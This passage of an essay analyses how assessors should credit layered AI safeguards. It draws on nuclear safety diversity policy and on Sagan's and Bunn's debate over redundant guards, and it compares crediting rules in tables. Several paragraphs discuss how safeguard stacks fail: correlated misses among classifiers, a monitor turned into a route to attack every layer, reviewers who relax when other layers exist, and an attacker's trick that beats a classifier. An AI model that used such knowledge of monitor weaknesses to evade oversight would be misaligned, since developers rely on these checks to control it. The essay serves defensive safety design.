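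The Limerick project is the clearest sign of change, but it doesn't show that the relaxed policy led to more upgrades. The NRC (2026) approved the project in January 2026, making Limerick the first operating US plant allowed to replace multiple analogue safety systems with a single digital one. Constellation was already working on the detailed design in 2022, before the policy changed, and kept a separate diverse system afterwards. The project also had support from the US Department of Energy, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC OKs I&C upgrade for Limerick*.

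No study appears to have isolated the policy's effect. That would require counting the upgrades that operators considered, proposed and abandoned before and after 2023, and adjusting for electricity prices, licence extensions and government support. The claim is plausible, and people with direct experience have made it, but the size of any effect is unknown.

The nuclear record is also a poor test of whether a worst-case default encourages measurement, because a default can only do that if the assessor will accept the results. Under the original nuclear policy, a low measured probability of shared failure wouldn't have excused operators from providing diversity, so they had little reason to collect failure data. *Operating Experience Data Analysis for Digital Instrumentation and Control System Reliability* (Liu and Ma, 2026) still describes common-cause failures and reliability estimates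 for digital systems as challenges, more than thirty years after that policy, but this doesn't show that a default would fail to encourage measurement if assessors accepted the results.

### When an extra layer does harm

The objection takes for granted that more layers are better. The political scientist Scott Sagan questioned this in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), after experts had urged US nuclear facilities to hire more guards following the attacks of September 2001. He gave three reasons why more guards might make a facility less secure:

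- A new guard may be working with the attackers and could disable the whole defence, which Sagan calls a common-mode error.
- Guards may shirk because they expect their colleagues to do the work.
- Managers may overcompensate, taking bigger risks because they feel better protected.

All three have counterparts in safeguard stacks. A monitor with access to every other layer can become a way to attack them all. A reviewer who knows that two classifiers have already screened a request may approve it after a glance. A company may give a model wider access because it has added another filter, and end up with more risk than before.

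It is less clear how large these effects are. Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, replied that Sagan's result depends on assumed numbers for which nobody had public data. In Sagan's model of shirking, one guard is 75% effective, and each new guard takes 15 percentage points off everyone's effectiveness. Bunn compares this with a model in which each new guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15% of its current value, and another in which the reduction is 5%. If the guards otherwise fail independently, the models give these results:

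| Guards | Team effectiveness, minus 15 points each time | Team effectiveness, minus 15% each time | Team effectiveness, minus 5% each time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a sixth guard makes the team useless, while under Bunn's mildest one, the sixth guard helps slightly. Extra guards can also make their colleagues more effective. Some guards had said they would probably run from a serious attack because they felt outgunned, and Bunn expects a larger force would be more likely to fight. He also cites interviews suggesting that, when the NRC ordered more security after 2001, some plants made guards work longer hours or hired new ones with weaker background checks and less training. A rule requiring more safeguard layers quickly could similarly lower the quality of each one.

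In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Those results depend on assumptions about how guards behave. Bunn suggests measuring how real guards behave in mock attacks. An AI developer could do something similar by adding known harmful requests to its reviewers' queue and comparing how many they catch when they believe other layers are running and when they believe they are the only layer.

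Extra layers also refuse more harmless requests. If three layers each wrongly refuse 1% of them, the stack refuses between 1% and 3%, depending on how much those errors overlap. Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack did worse than this, refusing harmless requests that no safeguard had refused on its own. A near copy adds few new refusals because it makes the same mistakes as the original, while a dissimilar layer may add a full percentage point. Assuming layers are independent therefore favors copies, which earn full credit and add few wrongful refusals. Under a fixed worst-case rule, neither kind of layer earns credit and both add some wrongful refusals, so a developer has a reason to remove them.

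Concentrating on one layer is sometimes better. In *When is defense in depth unhelpful?*, a forum post on AI safety, OscarD (2025) argues that a capable attacker may get past any number of weak defences with little extra effort. A company facing a state's hackers might then do better with one very secure layer than with many consumer-grade ones. OscarD also concedes that an argument for a single strong layer may contain an unnoticed flaw.

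Suppose the developer in the running example can either halve the output classifier's miss rate or add a new layer, but not both. The new layer is certainly better if it would catch more than half of the attempts that currently get past the stack and the improved classifier would catch at most half of them. The improved classifier might catch far fewer, because the other layers may already catch the attempts it newly stops. The separate miss rates don't show how many of these attempts either option would catch, but the developer can find out by running the attempts through all the layers.

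### What different schedules pay for

An assessor who wants to reward useful layers could choose a rule between independence and the worst case. To compare such rules, suppose a developer has only the output classifier, which misses 50 of 1,000 attempts, and can add one of two layers. A near copy also misses 5% and catches none of those 50. An unlike layer misses 10% but catches 45 of the 50, so 5 attempts get past both. The table shows the joint miss rate that each rule would credit:

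| Rule | Near copy | Unlike layer, no joint test | Unlike layer, after a joint test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual result in the test | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Independence | 0.25% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Common-cause term with a beta factor of 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Independence, with a cap at 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Credit for diversity shown in design documents | 5% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| Fixed worst-case rule | 5% | 5% | 5% |
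| Worst-case default | 5% | 5% | 1.2% |

Assuming independence gives more credit to the near copy than to the dissimilar layer, because the copy has the lower miss rate, and adding a common-cause term doesn't change that. The term limits how much credit a developer can gain from a long series of copies, but a single beta factor applies equally to copies and dissimilar layers. An assessor could fix this by using a higher factor for similar layers, but would then need to know which layers are similar.

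The cap prevents absurd claims, but it gives a copy of an existing layer as much credit as a more useful layer. Once a developer has reached the cap by adding one copy, they have no reason to add anything more useful. If the cap has no exceptions, testing the layers together adds no credit either.

Credit for documented diversity gives the right answer for both layers in the table, and it takes less work than a joint test. It fails when layers differ only on paper. A second language-model judge from another company could qualify for full credit, although such judges shared many misses in Yang's tests. Campbell describes a similar problem in nuclear plants, where two diverse systems built from the same faulty requirements will both do the wrong thing. Two classifiers with different designs could likewise miss the same requests if the developer trained both on the same incomplete definition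 of a dangerous request.

Only the worst-case default rewards a company for testing its layers jointly. If the joint test finds 5 misses in 1,000 trials, the company is credited with a miss rate of 1.2%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval. A layer that nearly copies an existing one would earn no credit. A small company that can't see each layer's verdicts can't run the test, so it would get no credit even for a good layer that differs from the others. For that company, worst-case crediting still removes the reason to add layers unless its supplier runs the test.

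The assessor could partly answer that objection by separately requiring that the stack still work after its best layer has been defeated. If an attacker found a trick that always beat the output classifier, the near copy would probably let every attempt through too, while the different layer would stop 90% of them if its miss rate held. The company would then have to keep a second, different layer even though its credited joint miss rate would stay at 5%.
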